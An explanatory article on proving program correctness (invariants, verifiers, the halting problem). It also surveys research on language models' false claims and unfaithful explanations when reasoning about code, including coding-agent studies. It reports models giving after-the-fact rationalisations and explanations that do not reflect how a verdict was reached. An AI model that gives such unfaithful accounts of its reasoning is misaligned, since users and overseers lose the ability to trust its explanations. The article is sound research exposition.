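# Plausible-sounding and machine-checked reasoning about program correctness

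## What it takes to show that a program is correct

A program is correct when it meets its specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must do. The same code can therefore be correct under one specification and wrong under another. Since the 1960s, computer scientists have developed ways to establish correctness by reasoning from the text of the program, much as a mathematician proves a theorem. *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969) gave rules of inference for this reasoning, and later methods still build on them.

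Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now produce reasoning about program correctness on request. A programmer can paste in a function and ask whether it is correct, whether it does the same job as another function, or whether it always finishes. The model returns a verdict ("correct", "equivalent", "terminates") and usually an explanation that reads well but may not prove anything. Judging whether it does takes some idea of what a proof about code contains. One small function is enough to introduce nearly all of what such a proof contains.

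### A function and an argument for it

The Python function below should return the largest number in a non-empty list of whole numbers. The variable `best` holds the largest number found so far, and `i` is the position the loop will look at next. Python counts positions from 0, so `values[0]` is the first element.

```
def largest(values):
    best = 0
    i = 0
    while i < len(values):
        if values[i] > best:
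            best = values[i]
        i = i + 1
    return best
```

Here is an argument that it works:

> The function goes through the list once, from left to right, and `best` always holds the largest value seen so far. A bigger element replaces it, and a smaller one leaves it unchanged. The loop compares every element with `best`, so it cannot miss one, and it stops because `i` grows by one each time. When it stops, `best` is the largest element of the whole list.

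Most of this is true, and three quick tests are consistent with it. On [5, 3, 7], the running maximum goes from 0 to 5, stays at 5, and ends at 7. On [1], the function returns 1. On [2, 2], the first 2 replaces the 0 and the second changes nothing, so the function returns 2.

A test runs the program on one chosen input and compares the result with the correct one. A failed test shows that the program is wrong, but a passed test shows only that it is right for that input. This is why Edsger Dijkstra wrote in the note *EWD268* that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. Even if the input is a list of exactly two 32-bit integers, there are 2^64 possibilities, and a machine running a billion tests a second would need about 585 years to try them all. Hoare wrote that programmers instead find a reasonably wide variety of cases on which the program seems to work, and then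 believe that it always will.

### Saying what "correct" means

To do better, one first has to write down the claim. A precondition states what must be true of the inputs before the program starts, and a postcondition states what must be true of the result. For this function:

- Precondition: `values` has at least one element.
- Postcondition A: the result is an element of `values`.
- Postcondition B: the result is at least as large as every element of `values`.

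Debian's *maximum.dfy*, an example file that comes with the verification language Dafny, has the same precondition and the same two postconditions. It also contains a short lemma that A and B together leave only one possible answer. Suppose two numbers satisfy A and B. The first is an element of the list, so the second is at least as large as the first. By the same argument, the first is at least as large as the second, so they are equal. A specification with only one of the two postconditions would accept useless functions, such as one that always returns the first element, which satisfies A. A comment at the top of the file mistakenly calls the two postconditions "preconditions", but this doesn't affect the proof because Dafny ignores comments.

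Hoare wrote P{Q}R for the claim that if P is true before program Q starts, R will be true when it completes. This is partial correctness, which guarantees R only, in his words, "provided that the program successfully terminates". A function that runs forever on every input is partially correct under any specification, because it never returns a wrong result. Total correctness also requires the program to finish on every input that meets the precondition P.

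### The three conditions on a loop invariant

Straight-line code is easy to reason about, one line after another. A loop is harder because it may run any number of times, and a proof has to cover them all. The standard device is the loop invariant, a statement that holds before the loop starts and after every pass through it. To prove a postcondition, an invariant must meet three conditions:

1. It is true at entry, when the loop is about to begin.
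2. Each pass preserves it: if it holds before a pass, it holds again afterwards.
3. It is strong enough at exit: together with the fact that the loop has stopped, it implies the postcondition.

Furia, Meyer and Velder (2012), in *Loop invariants*, call the first two conditions initiation and consecution. Together they amount to mathematical induction on the number of passes through the loop. The third makes the invariant useful, but an invariant strong enough to meet it may fail the second. The beginner's guide to Dafny illustrates this with a loop that raises `i` from 0 to `n` one step at a time, where the goal is to prove that `i` equals `n` afterwards. The invariant `0 <= i` holds after every pass but is too weak, since it allows `i` to exceed `n`. The invariant `0 <= i < n` is too strong, because the last pass takes `i` from `n - 1` to `n` and breaks it. The invariant `0 <= i <= n` holds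 after every pass and is strong enough to prove the goal.

Postcondition B can be proved for the function above. The invariant is that `i` lies between 0 and n, the length of the list, and that `best` is at least as large as every element before position `i`. This holds at entry because there are no elements before position 0. Each pass extends the claim by one element, and at exit `i` equals n, so the claim covers the whole list. The function therefore never returns a number smaller than some element of the list.

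Postcondition A cannot be proved, because it is false. On [-5, -3], neither element is greater than 0, so `best` stays 0 and the function returns 0 instead of -3. The obvious invariant, "`best` is an element of the list", fails at entry, where `best` is 0 and the precondition does not guarantee that the list contains 0. The weaker invariant "`best` is 0 or an element of the list" is true at entry and remains true after every pass, but at exit it shows only that the result is 0 or an element. No other invariant can work, because any statement that met all three conditions would prove A.

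The bug appears exactly when every number in the list is negative, and none of the three tests contained a negative number. The prose argument included the right invariant ("`best` always holds the largest value seen so far") but left out the check of the first condition. If the precondition had required at least one non-negative number, the same code would have been correct.

### The repaired function and its proof

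The repair is to replace `best = 0` with `best = values[0]`. The precondition now matters, since an empty list has no first element and the program would crash on it. The full invariant has three parts:

- `0 <= i <= n`
- `best` is an element of `values`
- `best >= values[j]` for every position `j` with `0 <= j < i`

At entry, `i` is 0 and `best` is the first element, so the first two parts hold, and the third holds because there are no earlier elements. During a pass through the loop, if `values[i]` is greater than `best`, it becomes the new `best`. It is an element of the list, and it exceeds the old `best`, which was at least as large as every earlier element. Otherwise, `best` is unchanged and is at least as large as `values[i]`. In both cases, `best` is now at least as large as every element up to and including `values[i]`, so the third part still holds when `i` increases by 1. The first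 part also holds, because the loop only runs while `i` is less than n, so `i + 1` is at most n. At exit, `i` is at least n, and by the invariant it is at most n, so it equals n. The third part of the invariant is then postcondition B, and the second part is postcondition A.

That proves partial correctness. Proving termination also requires a ranking function, a quantity that falls with every pass and cannot fall forever. Here, `n - i` works because it is a whole number, the invariant keeps it from going below 0, and each pass lowers it by 1. The loop therefore ends after n passes. Furia and colleagues call this quantity a "loop variant". In Dafny, it goes into a `decreases` clause, which the tool can often infer.

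The termination proof is easy to underrate. Without the line `i = i + 1`, the repaired function still satisfies all three invariant conditions, for the same reasons as before, so it is still partially correct. But it runs forever on every non-empty list, because `i` stays at 0.

### Who or what checks the proof

A reader could still miss a mistake in the argument just given, because it is written in prose. A verifier removes that risk by checking mechanically whether code meets a formal specification. Dafny is one verifier, and Verus, which checks Rust programs, is another. The programmer supplies the code, the specification and the loop invariants. The verifier turns each obligation into a logical formula and passes it to an automatic solver (Z3, in Dafny's case), which tries to prove that no values make the formula false. If it succeeds, the obligation holds for all inputs. For the broken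 function with the invariant "`best` is an element of the list", the entry obligation amounts to "if the list is non-empty, it contains 0", which is false for lists such as [-5, -3]. A rejection is harder to interpret. According to the guide to Dafny, the two main causes are a mismatch between code and specification and a prover too weak to find a proof, and it can be hard to tell which is responsible. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ALGOVERI* that the solver may also run forever or return "unknown". Rejecting correct code is a false rejection, and accepting incorrect code is a false acceptance. A checker is sound if it never accepts a false claim of the kind it checks, even if it produces many false rejections.

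With a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes the proof out in full, or writes commands that build it, and a small trusted program checks every step. This depends less on an automatic search happening to succeed, but it takes the author more work. Zhao and colleagues present the same example in Dafny, Verus and Lean, a search for the first position in a sorted list whose element is not below a target. The Dafny version needs three invariants and one extra assertion. The Lean version replaces the loop with a function that calls itself, passes the invariant as an argument at each call, and states the ranking function (list length minus position) explicitly. All these systems still rely on a trusted base, which is everything that must be trusted for the proof to hold, such as the checker, the compiler and the hardware.

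People also ask models and tools whether two programs are equivalent. *EquiBench* (2025), a set of test problems for language models, uses the standard definition of equivalence, which is identical outputs for all possible inputs. The broken and repaired functions agree on every list that contains a number of 0 or more, but they are not equivalent because their outputs differ on [-5, -3]. That list is a witness, meaning evidence that exhibits one case. A witness is one kind of certificate, which is any evidence, attached to a verdict, that a simple program can check. No single list could show that two functions *are* equivalent. Similarly, one endless run disproves the claim that a program terminates on all inputs, but no number of finished runs proves it.

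No procedure can decide in every case whether a program halts, whether it is correct, or whether it is equivalent to another program. Alan Turing proved this for halting in 1936. Suppose a procedure could always tell, for any program and any input, whether the program halts. Then one could write a program D that takes a program's text, uses the procedure to check whether that program halts when run on its own text, and then loops forever if the answer is "halts" and stops if the answer is "runs forever". Given its own text, D halts exactly when the procedure answers that it doesn't, so the procedure is wrong about D. The same limit applies to correctness and equivalence. Take any program p and input x, and write a function that runs p on x, throws the output away, and then returns the largest element of its list by the repaired method. That function is totally correct, and equivalent to the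 repaired one, only if p halts on x. A procedure that decided correctness or equivalence in every case would therefore also decide halting. Rice's theorem, cited for this purpose in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026), extends the result to every non-trivial property of what programs do.

The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs. People can still prove particular programs correct, as with the repaired function above, and a sound tool can still be useful if it returns "unknown" when it cannot reach an answer.

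### False steps and unfaithful explanations

The prose argument for the broken function contains a false step, a statement that the program, its libraries or the task description contradicts. Anyone can show this from the code, without knowing who or what produced the argument. A language model's explanation can also misreport how the model reached its verdict. Perhaps the function's name and familiar shape led the model to answer "correct", and it produced the argument about the loop afterwards. That explanation would be unfaithful even if every statement in it about the code were true. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting unfaithful explanations, uses the term "post-hoc reasoning" for steps that a model constructs to rationalise an answer it has already settled on. An explanation can also be faithful when the argument is bad, as it is if the model really did reach its verdict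 by reasoning that "`best` always holds the largest value seen so far".

The literature does not consistently distinguish these terms. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes confusion over "faithfulness" and separates it from plausibility, the appearance of coherence. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) offers two definitions. Under the weaker one, a wrong intermediate step is enough to make a chain of thought (the text a model writes while working towards an answer) unfaithful, which merges incorrectness with unfaithfulness. The paper notes that even a chain with no errors may be an explanation after the fact, and that a reader can't tell this from the text. Its stronger definition relies on intervention, in which the experimenter alters the intermediate step and checks whether the answer changes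 accordingly.

Some evidence suggests that unfaithfulness and error do not reliably occur together in practice. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link, across models and datasets, between its overall measures of unfaithfulness and whether the answer was right, although for one Qwen model a component of the measure was higher for wrong answers on all three datasets. This is only indirect evidence, because the tasks were mathematics and multi-step questions rather than code, and the study looked at wrong answers rather than false steps.

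Which failure matters depends on what one wants to know. For someone who needs the largest element of a list, a valid proof is enough, regardless of how the model arrived at it. Someone deciding whether to trust the model's next verdict has more reason to worry about unfaithfulness. If the model reached this verdict because the function is named `largest`, it may well give the same verdict on the next function with that name, regardless of what the first line sets `best` to.

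## False steps in model explanations of code: kinds, frequency and effect

The prose argument for the broken `largest` function had one gap, a missing check that the invariant holds before the loop starts. Language models' explanations go wrong in more varied ways, and the mix of errors depends on the task. Models make different errors when they answer a question about a short function than when they work out its output by hand or repair a large code base.

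### Questions about a piece of code

In *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025), Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues gave Google's Gemini models tools for searching and reading a code base and asked them the kinds of questions that come up in code review. They mainly aimed to translate the models' explanations into logic and check them mechanically, but they also read wrong answers by hand and sorted the errors into three classes.

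The first class is a wrong assumption about what the code means. Their example, rewritten here in a simpler form, looks for a character in a string from a given position onwards:

```
int find(char *str, char wanted, unsigned start) {
    unsigned i = start;
    unsigned len = strlen(str);
    while (str[i] != 0 && i < len) {
        if (str[i] == wanted) return i;
        i = i + 1;
    }
    return -1;
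}
```

In C and C++, a string ends with a zero character, `strlen` counts the characters before it, and a program can read past the end. Sistla and colleagues asked a model whether the access `str[i]` is safe, assuming that `str` is a proper string. In several runs the model answered yes, because the condition `i < len` keeps `i` within bounds. But the loop test is evaluated from left to right, so the program reads `str[i]` before it compares `i` with `len`. For the string "hello", which has length 5, a call with `start` equal to 9 reads memory outside the string. The model described each half of the test correctly but falsely claimed that the second half protects the first. In other runs, it answered that the access is safe only if `start` is a valid position.

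In the second class, the explanation leaves out cases that matter. The example is even shorter:

```
char foo(char *x, int len, int index) {
    if (index < len) return x[index];
    return 0;
}
```

In the question, `len` is the size of the buffer `x`, and the model answered that the test prevents any access outside the buffer. The test stops an index that is too large, but -1 is also less than `len`, and `x[-1]` lies before the start of the buffer. The pointer `x` could also be null, in which case there is no buffer to read. The argument for `largest` also failed on negative numbers because it, too, covered only the inputs that come to mind first.

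Some runs did mention the negative index and the null pointer. But the answer that Sistla and colleagues print as correct also contains a false step. It states that a non-negative `index` will pass the test if `len` is negative, although no non-negative number is less than a negative one.

The third class is a guess about library code. One version of a program runs a block if `session_input.has_value()` is true, and the other runs it if `IsEmpty(session_input)` is false. The model classified the two versions as equivalent on the assumption that C++ programmers conventionally design such functions as opposites. In this code base, however, `has_value` returns a stored flag, while `IsEmpty` checks whether the message takes up zero bytes. If the flag is true and the message takes up zero bytes, the first version runs the block and the second skips it.

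When Sistla and colleagues supplied the two definitions, the model gave the same wrong answer, now writing that both conditions mean that the session has data. Since it had everything it needed, the error belongs in the first class as much as in the third. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* suggests a possible cause in its title. The experimenters gave models the formal rules of a simplified version of C, which the experimenters could change at will, and tested whether the models followed those rules or fell back on habits from training. Such a habit would explain why the familiar meaning of the name `IsEmpty` outweighed its definition.

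Sistla and colleagues also put 20 hand-picked equivalence questions to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and eight of its verdicts were wrong. In six of the eight, the model called different programs equivalent. One of these pairs was the `find` function and a copy that fixes its bug by swapping the two halves of the loop test. The model wrote that both loops run from `start` to `len - 1` and stop at the same point, which is true only if `start` is small enough. The same oversight was behind the wrong safety verdict. In another pair, one program sets the size field of a cache before allocating memory, and the other sets it only after the allocation succeeds. The field therefore ends up with different values if the allocation fails, but the model assumed that the calling code would handle this. In the remaining two errors, the model called equivalent programs different because it had not fetched all the relevant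 code, such as the body of a function named `value`.

Most of these wrong verdicts called faulty code correct, and a larger study suggests the same tendency. Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues, in *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, ran 14 models on 500 verification tasks in C. Most of the models reliably confirmed properties that hold, but their ability to detect violations varied widely and dropped sharply as programs got longer. This pattern fits the idea that explanations tend to leave out cases, because overlooking a case can make a model miss a bug but will rarely make it report one that doesn't exist.

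The error rate also depends on how much of the answer the question reveals. Sistla and colleagues asked the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash to explain 20 bugs, five times each, in which a program used memory before setting its value. Humans judged 88 of the 100 explanations valid. The model's input included a record of the calls that led to the failure and made clear that there was a bug to find.

### Working out the output for one input

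A more basic task is to predict what a program does on a single input without running it. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues, 2025) tests this in four models that write out a chain of thought: DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet. Each of the 427 Python programs had twelve inputs, five ordinary, five at the limits of what the program allows, and two invalid. Accuracy ranged from 85% to 98%, depending on the model, the source of the programs and the kind of input. All the models failed more often on inputs at the limits than on ordinary ones.

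The researchers then went through the failed runs, marked the statement at which the reasoning first departed from the real execution, and grouped the causes into nine categories. Their counts for valid inputs add up to about 1,400 failures:

| Category | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 670 | Evaluating 2 + 3 + 1 + (4/2) as 9 |
| Indexing | 127 | Treating `range(-11, 0, -1)` as a list of numbers when it is empty |
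| Misreported final output | 116 | Reaching "aaayyyaba" and then reporting "aaayyyaab" |
| Skipped statements | 113 | Leaving out updates inside a loop |
| No verification of facts | 99 | Taking 2,639 for a prime, although it is 7 × 13 × 29 |
| Misread input | 97 | Getting the length of the input wrong |
| Control flow | 89 | Judging two different characters equal in an `if` test |
| Misjudged built-in functions | 55 | Producing a wrong value for an MD5 hash |
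| Hallucination | 34 | Inventing large numbers instead of computing them |

Nearly half of the failures were errors in calculation, conversion or counting. In about half of all cases, the reasoning first went wrong at an assignment or arithmetic update; loops and conditions accounted for much of the rest. The programs that caused failures were structurally simpler on average than those that didn't, with a mean cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through the code) of 2.78 compared with 4.10. A likely reason is that even a short function can require long calculations. For example, converting a huge number to binary takes only a few lines of code with hardly any logic, but a model can easily make mistakes when it works through the conversion in text.

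Abdollahi and colleagues also tested the effect of correcting the false step. For each of 439 computation errors, they wrote and ran a line of Python to redo the miscalculated step, then gave the model the correct value and its own reasoning up to that step. This fixed about 58% of the answers, but 181 were still wrong. In some of those cases the model failed to use the correct value, and in others it made a new mistake later.

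The researchers examined only runs with a wrong output, so the table shows how predictions fail but not how often correct predictions involve a false step. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may calculate better. The task also covers only part of what an explanation of correctness has to do, since a perfect trace of one run establishes no more than a passed test does.

### Reasoning about every input at once

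Abstract interpretation is a mechanical method of reasoning about all inputs. It runs the program on descriptions of many values at once, instead of on single values. In the simplest version, each description is an interval, such as "`a` lies between 0 and 6". Mitchell, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Formally Reason as Abstract Interpreters for Program Analysis?*, a paper they later published as *Understanding Formal Reasoning Failures in LLMs as Abstract Interpreters*, use a small program as their example. The right-hand column shows the interval for `a` at each point:

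```
a := read()              [-inf, inf]
if a > 6 then            [7, inf]
    a := 0               [0, 0]
else                     [-inf, 6]
    skip                 [-inf, 6]
end                      [-inf, 6]
while a < 6 do           [-inf, 5]
    a := a + 1           [-inf, 6]
end                      [6, 6]
```

The user can type any number, so `a` starts with no limits. The condition narrows its interval to [7, inf] in the first branch and [-inf, 6] in the second. Where the branches meet, the analysis takes the smallest interval that covers both results. For the loop, it combines the interval from before the loop with the one from the end of the loop body, and repeats this until nothing changes. On leaving the loop, `a` is at most 6 and the loop condition is false, so `a` is exactly 6 whatever the user typed.

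For some loops, the analysis would have to repeat many times. If `a` starts at 0, the interval grows to [0, 1], then [0, 2], and so on up to the limit. When a bound keeps moving, an operation called widening replaces it with infinity so that the analysis can stop sooner. The result, [0, inf], is less precise but still sound, meaning it contains every value the variable can take at that point.

Mitchell and colleagues asked four models to carry out this procedure on 22 programs from a software verification competition, and checked the resulting intervals with an established verification tool. With the better of two prompts, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave sound intervals at every point in 20 of the programs, and GPT-4o did so in 13. The other prompt asked the models to write an equation for each point in the program and then solve the equations by repeated updating. The equations were nearly always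 right, so the models could evidently interpret each line. They went wrong during the long process of solving the equations, often because they kept returning to points whose intervals had already stopped changing.

The paper describes three recurring failures. Sometimes the models omitted an operation or applied it wrongly. Gemini, for example, applied the condition `i <= 9` to the interval [0, 0] and got [0, 9], although a condition cannot widen an interval. In long programs, the models mixed up the order of states. On a program with six nested loops, DeepSeek-R1 applied the effects of statements before it had reached them. The third failure, which Mitchell and colleagues call short-circuiting, is giving a final interval that the written steps could not have produced. They suspect that the model used information from outside the procedure. If so, the written steps are also an unfaithful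 explanation.

These models date from early 2025 or earlier, and the stronger ones already did better on some of the hard cases. On the program with six nested loops, DeepSeek-R1 gave sound intervals at 31 of 33 points when it worked from equations, while OpenAI's o1 did so at only eight.

### False claims in real programming work

Programmers now hand whole repairs to coding agents, models that read files, run commands and edit code in a loop. In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined such agents' chains of thought claim by claim. They ran four models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which an agent has to change a real code repository so that a set of validation tests passes. The 400 runs contained 28,001 steps. The models were DeepSeek-V3.2 and its successor V4.1-Flash, and Qwen3.6-27B and its successor Qwen3.8-27B, all with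 open weights. The study excludes commercial models because they usually hide their chain of thought, so its figures may not hold for the leading commercial systems.

GPT-5.6-Luna, a model that was not among the four, extracted every statement about the task that evidence could settle. There were four types:

- how the existing code or its libraries behave
- where the existing code falls short of the task
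- what the task requires
- whether a proposed mechanism would meet a requirement

The extraction excluded plans, progress notes and statements about the agent's own edits. The last exclusion is unfortunate, because users would most like to rely on claims such as "my change handles empty lists". The extraction produced 76,537 claims, or 191 per run, from less than a fifth of the text. Two authors checked 2,149 of them and accepted 93.3% as properly extracted and classified.

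A second agent, also built on GPT-5.6-Luna, then judged every claim. It worked in a fresh copy of the original repository, where it could read the code, run tests and look up library documentation. It could not see the patch (the edits the coding agent submitted) or the test results. It supported 81.8% of the claims, refuted 11.2% and left 7.1% undecided.

Because a model made these judgments, the authors checked all 896 claims it had refuted in 40 of the runs and confirmed 773 of the refutations, or 86.3%. Scaling the 11.2% down accordingly, they estimate that at least 9.6% of all claims are false. They call this a lower bound because nobody checked how many false claims the assessor had missed. The assessor had refuted only 150 of the 182 damaging false claims that the authors later found by reading the failed runs themselves. The estimate also covers working text, which includes guesses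 that an agent soon drops, so the rate in finished explanations could be lower. The study did not measure that rate.

Only 5.5% of the agents' claims about the requirements were false, compared with 13.5% of claims about existing code and 14.7% of claims about whether a mechanism would work. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that an agent can usually read the requirements in the task description, but has to infer how existing code behaves after reading only part of it, and has to predict whether a mechanism will work before its code exists.

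Of the confirmed false claims, 11.3% referred to a wrong or non-existent object, such as an invented field name, while 53.3% named the right object but misdescribed what it does. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.2 added a validation method to a program's settings for the Redis database and wrote that the configuration loader would call it. The loader only validates top-level sections, so the method never ran and the program kept accepting invalid settings. Every name in that explanation existed, so looking up the names would not have revealed the error. Another 24.7% of the false claims stated something too broadly, and 10.7% left out cases or facts. Most errors about requirements were of these last two kinds. The agent identified the right requirement but applied it to too many or too few cases.

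### Why a count of false steps predicts failure poorly

Counting false claims is a poor way to spot a bad run. Of the 212 runs that passed the validation tests, 205 (96.7%) contained at least one false claim. The two runs with the most false claims, 128 each, both succeeded.

The number of false claims in a run mostly reflects how much the agent wrote. Failed runs contained more false claims on average than successful runs, 25.2 compared with 17.9, but they also contained more claims of every kind. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's failed runs, for instance, contained 1.97 times as many false claims as its successful ones and 1.62 times as many claims overall. The share of claims that were false was only 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points higher in failed runs, depending on the model, and task difficulty might explain even that difference. On the 38 tasks that some models solved and others did not, the difference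 averaged 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from -0.2 to 4.0, so it may be zero.

Comparing model generations leads to the same conclusion. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 64 tasks where its predecessor had solved 43, yet it made 60% more false claims because it made about twice as many claims in total. Qwen3.8 solved 61 tasks where Qwen3.6 had solved 44, yet it made 130% more false claims. The share of its claims that were false also rose, from 9.8% to 12.0%, nearly all because it wrote far more about how existing code behaves, one of the topics on which all the models err most. A model that addresses harder questions will make more errors, but it may still produce a better patch.

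In the proof for the repaired `largest` function, a false step would leave everything after it unsupported. A chain of thought, by contrast, contains many statements on which nothing depends, and others that the agent later takes back. Wang and colleagues give examples of both. Qwen3.8 assumed that the Qt library treats version 5.4 as equal to 5.4.0, ran a check that failed, and corrected itself. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote that all the entries in a class use automatically generated names, though one doesn't. The entry it was adding did use a generated name, so the patch was fine.

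Test results are also an imperfect measure of whether a false claim did harm. In one passing run, Qwen3.8 reasoned that the task only required a component to accept a certain argument, and left the corresponding feature switched off. The benchmark does not run the only test that covers the missing behaviour.

### Tracing wrong patches to particular claims

Wang and colleagues examined the 188 failed runs to find which false claims contributed to defects. For each run, an author corrected the patch so that it passed the tests and met the requirements, which showed what had been wrong with it. The author then read the whole chain of thought and looked for false claims whose correction would have given the agent a chance to avoid a defect. They found at least one such claim in 127 runs (67.6%) and 182 in total. Most of the 127 runs contained just one.

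The assessing agent had refuted 4,741 claims in the same failed runs, so only about one false claim in 26 was directly linked to a defect. Detection alone is of limited use mainly because someone who investigated every refuted claim would spend nearly all their effort on statements that made no direct difference to the patch.

Claims about requirements made up a third of the damaging ones, although they were the least likely to be false. In one task, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had to reserve certain tags on a web forum for privileged users. Its long chain of thought included a brief guess about whether the tag comparison should be case-sensitive: "Probably exact." The forum software converts every tag to lower case before storing it, so the guess let an ordinary user bypass the permission check and create the reserved tag `locked` by typing LOCKED.

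The final experiment tested whether the link is causal. The researchers replayed each failed run up to just before submission, sent the agent a message correcting one damaging claim, and asked it to revise the patch. In 162 of 182 replays (89.0%), the new patch fixed the linked defect. The revisions changed a median of 13 lines, compared with 101 for the original patches. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 fixed the defect every time.

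However, only 21 of the 182 corrections (11.5%) turned a failed run into a successful one. When the researchers corrected all the damaging claims in a run at once, 22 of the 188 failed runs succeeded. Many patches had other defects. In the 127 runs with damaging claims, on average, the parts of the researchers' corrections that matched those claims covered only 40.1% of the lines that needed changing. In other cases, as with the forum tags, the tests never checked the repaired behaviour, so a real improvement left the result unchanged.

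The 89.0% is good evidence that the agents can use a correction, and somewhat weaker evidence that the false claim caused the defect. The agent received a message with true information relevant to the defect and a request for a revision, so it might have fixed the defect even if the original claim had played no part in how it wrote the code. A comparison with a message that pointed out the defect without mentioning the claim would have helped to separate these possibilities, but the paper reports none. The authors also chose the claims after seeing which tests had failed, and judged for themselves whether each new patch contained the fix. Still, the content of the claims makes it plausible in many cases that they caused the defects. For example, an agent that believes the loader will call its method has no reason to call it from anywhere else.

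In the other 61 failed runs, the authors found no false claim directly linked to a defect. Some defects arose only when the agent edited the files. Qwen3.6 wrote part of a patch by hand and gave its length as 77 lines instead of 81, so the submitted file lost its ending and the build failed. DeepSeek-V3.2 correctly listed a function among those it had to move to a new module. It deleted the function from the old module and imported it from the new one, but never added it there. Checking the claims in its chain of thought would not have caught this, because the plan was correct but the agent did not fully carry it out.

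## Right answers with wrong reasons

Few people go back and check the explanation for a verdict that turned out to be right, whereas a wrong patch gives them a reason to look for the false claim behind it. But a reviewer who calls the broken `largest` function incorrect because "the loop skips the last element" has the right verdict and a false reason, and will repair the wrong line. An explanation can also be true but have played no part in reaching the verdict.

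### Grading the reasons behind correct answers

The Python function below checks whether a string consists of the first letters of a list of words.

```
def isAcronym(words, s):
    return s == "".join([w[0] for w in words])
```

For the words "an" and "apple" and the string "a", the function builds "aa", compares it with "a" and returns `False`. Mistral, an open model with 7 billion parameters, correctly predicted `False`, but explained that the first letter of "apple" is not "a". CodeGemma, another small model, also predicted `False`, but wrote that each word begins with "a" but that the string does too, which is, if anything, a reason to answer `True`.

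Both answers come from an experiment in which human experts read the explanations behind correct predictions on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems. For the models specialised in code, the experts found flawed reasoning behind 10% to 50% of the correct predictions. Qwen2.5-Coder was near the bottom of that range at 13% and Mistral was near the top. For Llama 3.2, a general model with only 3 billion parameters, the figure was 61%. These are all small models. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, which the researchers also tested, did best on both accuracy and quality of reasoning, so the high figures are probably a poor guide to the strongest systems.

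A right answer is also weaker evidence of understanding when it is easy to guess. `isAcronym` can only return `True` or `False`, so a model that doesn't understand the function will still be right about half the time. A long string or a list of numbers is much harder to guess. Nearly all the verdicts that programmers ask for, such as "correct", "equivalent" and "terminates", are yes-or-no answers and so are easy to guess.

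In most of the researchers' printed examples, the model gives the answer first and the explanation afterwards. Unless the model has done some hidden working beforehand, an explanation that comes after the answer can't have produced it. In one odd case, GPT-5.2's explanation contradicted its answer. Asked for the largest product obtainable from -4, -5 and -4, which is 20, it answered 80, then correctly gave the product of all three as -80 in its explanation.

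The best evidence on verdicts about whether code is valid comes from scientific simulations. In *Solver to System*, Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) collected 32 Python programs that simulate heat, waves or fluid flow, and made a faulty version of each by, for example, flipping a sign or adding a spurious term. The faulty programs still run, but their physics is wrong. Two Google models first judged each program by reading it, then could take up to six actions, such as running a modified version, before giving a final verdict.

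When a model correctly called a program invalid, the researchers had a second model grade the reasons the first gave. Gemini 2.5 Flash, on its high thinking setting, made a false claim about the code in 21% of these cases and missed every defect responsible for the failure in 31%. It often noticed the numerical effects of a flipped sign but attributed them to another part of the program. The newer Gemini 3.7 Flash made false claims in only 3% to 5% of cases and always identified at least one line that the researchers had corrupted. The exact percentages are uncertain because a model did the grading and there were only 32 base programs, but the difference between the two generations is large.

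In *GRACE*, a study of reasoning about written passages rather than code, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) had people label every step in 437 chains of thought. Of the chains with at least one step that the passage contradicted or did not support, 49.5% still ended in the right answer. The researchers picked chains on which automatic judges had disagreed, so this figure isn't an estimate for ordinary use.

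A model can make correct claims about a piece of code while its prose explanation describes a different program. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, trained GPT-2, which at 124 million parameters is tiny by current standards, to write a prose explanation of a piece of code along with structured claims about it. One input was selection sort, which repeatedly finds the smallest remaining element and moves it into place. The structured claims were all correct: the running time grows with the square of the list's length, the extra memory is constant, and the code works. But the prose read "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass" and gave a running time proportional to the length. Across the examples the researchers reviewed, the prose stated the right running time about 18% of the time, compared with 33% for picking at random among the three options.

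The training also included a small classifier that had to predict the correct claims from the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally, as it wrote the explanation. The classifier did this almost perfectly, so the hidden states contained the correct information even while the model wrote about a different algorithm. Giving the classifier's objective up to 10,000 times more weight in training didn't improve the prose.

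The researchers trained the model on explanations that did not match the code, so they partly caused the wrong explanations themselves. The experiment therefore can't show how often this happens in models trained normally. It does show that neither a correct claim nor correct information inside the model guarantees that the accompanying explanation is about the same program.

### Rewriting the program without changing what it does

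Reading a model's explanations is slow, and experts can disagree about them. A faster check is to change the program's appearance but not its behaviour, and ask the model again. If its answer follows from what the code does, the answer should stay the same.

The researchers behind the LiveCodeBench grading used five such rewrites. They renamed variables, mirrored comparisons (`a < b` becomes `b > a`), swapped the branches of an `if`, turned `for` loops into `while` loops, and unrolled loops by writing out some of the passes. Swapping the branches, for instance, turns this function

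```
def score(values, limit):
    total = 0
    for v in values:
        if v < limit:
            total = total + 1
        else:
            total = total - 1
    return total
```

into this one:

```
def score(values, limit):
    total = 0
    for v in values:
        if not (v < limit):
            total = total - 1
        else:
            total = total + 1
    return total
```

They report that performance dropped by up to 70%, and some of the largest drops were in the strongest commercial models. For the small models, a single rewrite moved average accuracy by at most eight points, but it changed which programs they got right. Qwen2.5-Coder correctly predicted the outputs of 62% of the original programs and between 55% and 62% after each kind of rewrite, but it was right on at least one version of 93% of the programs.

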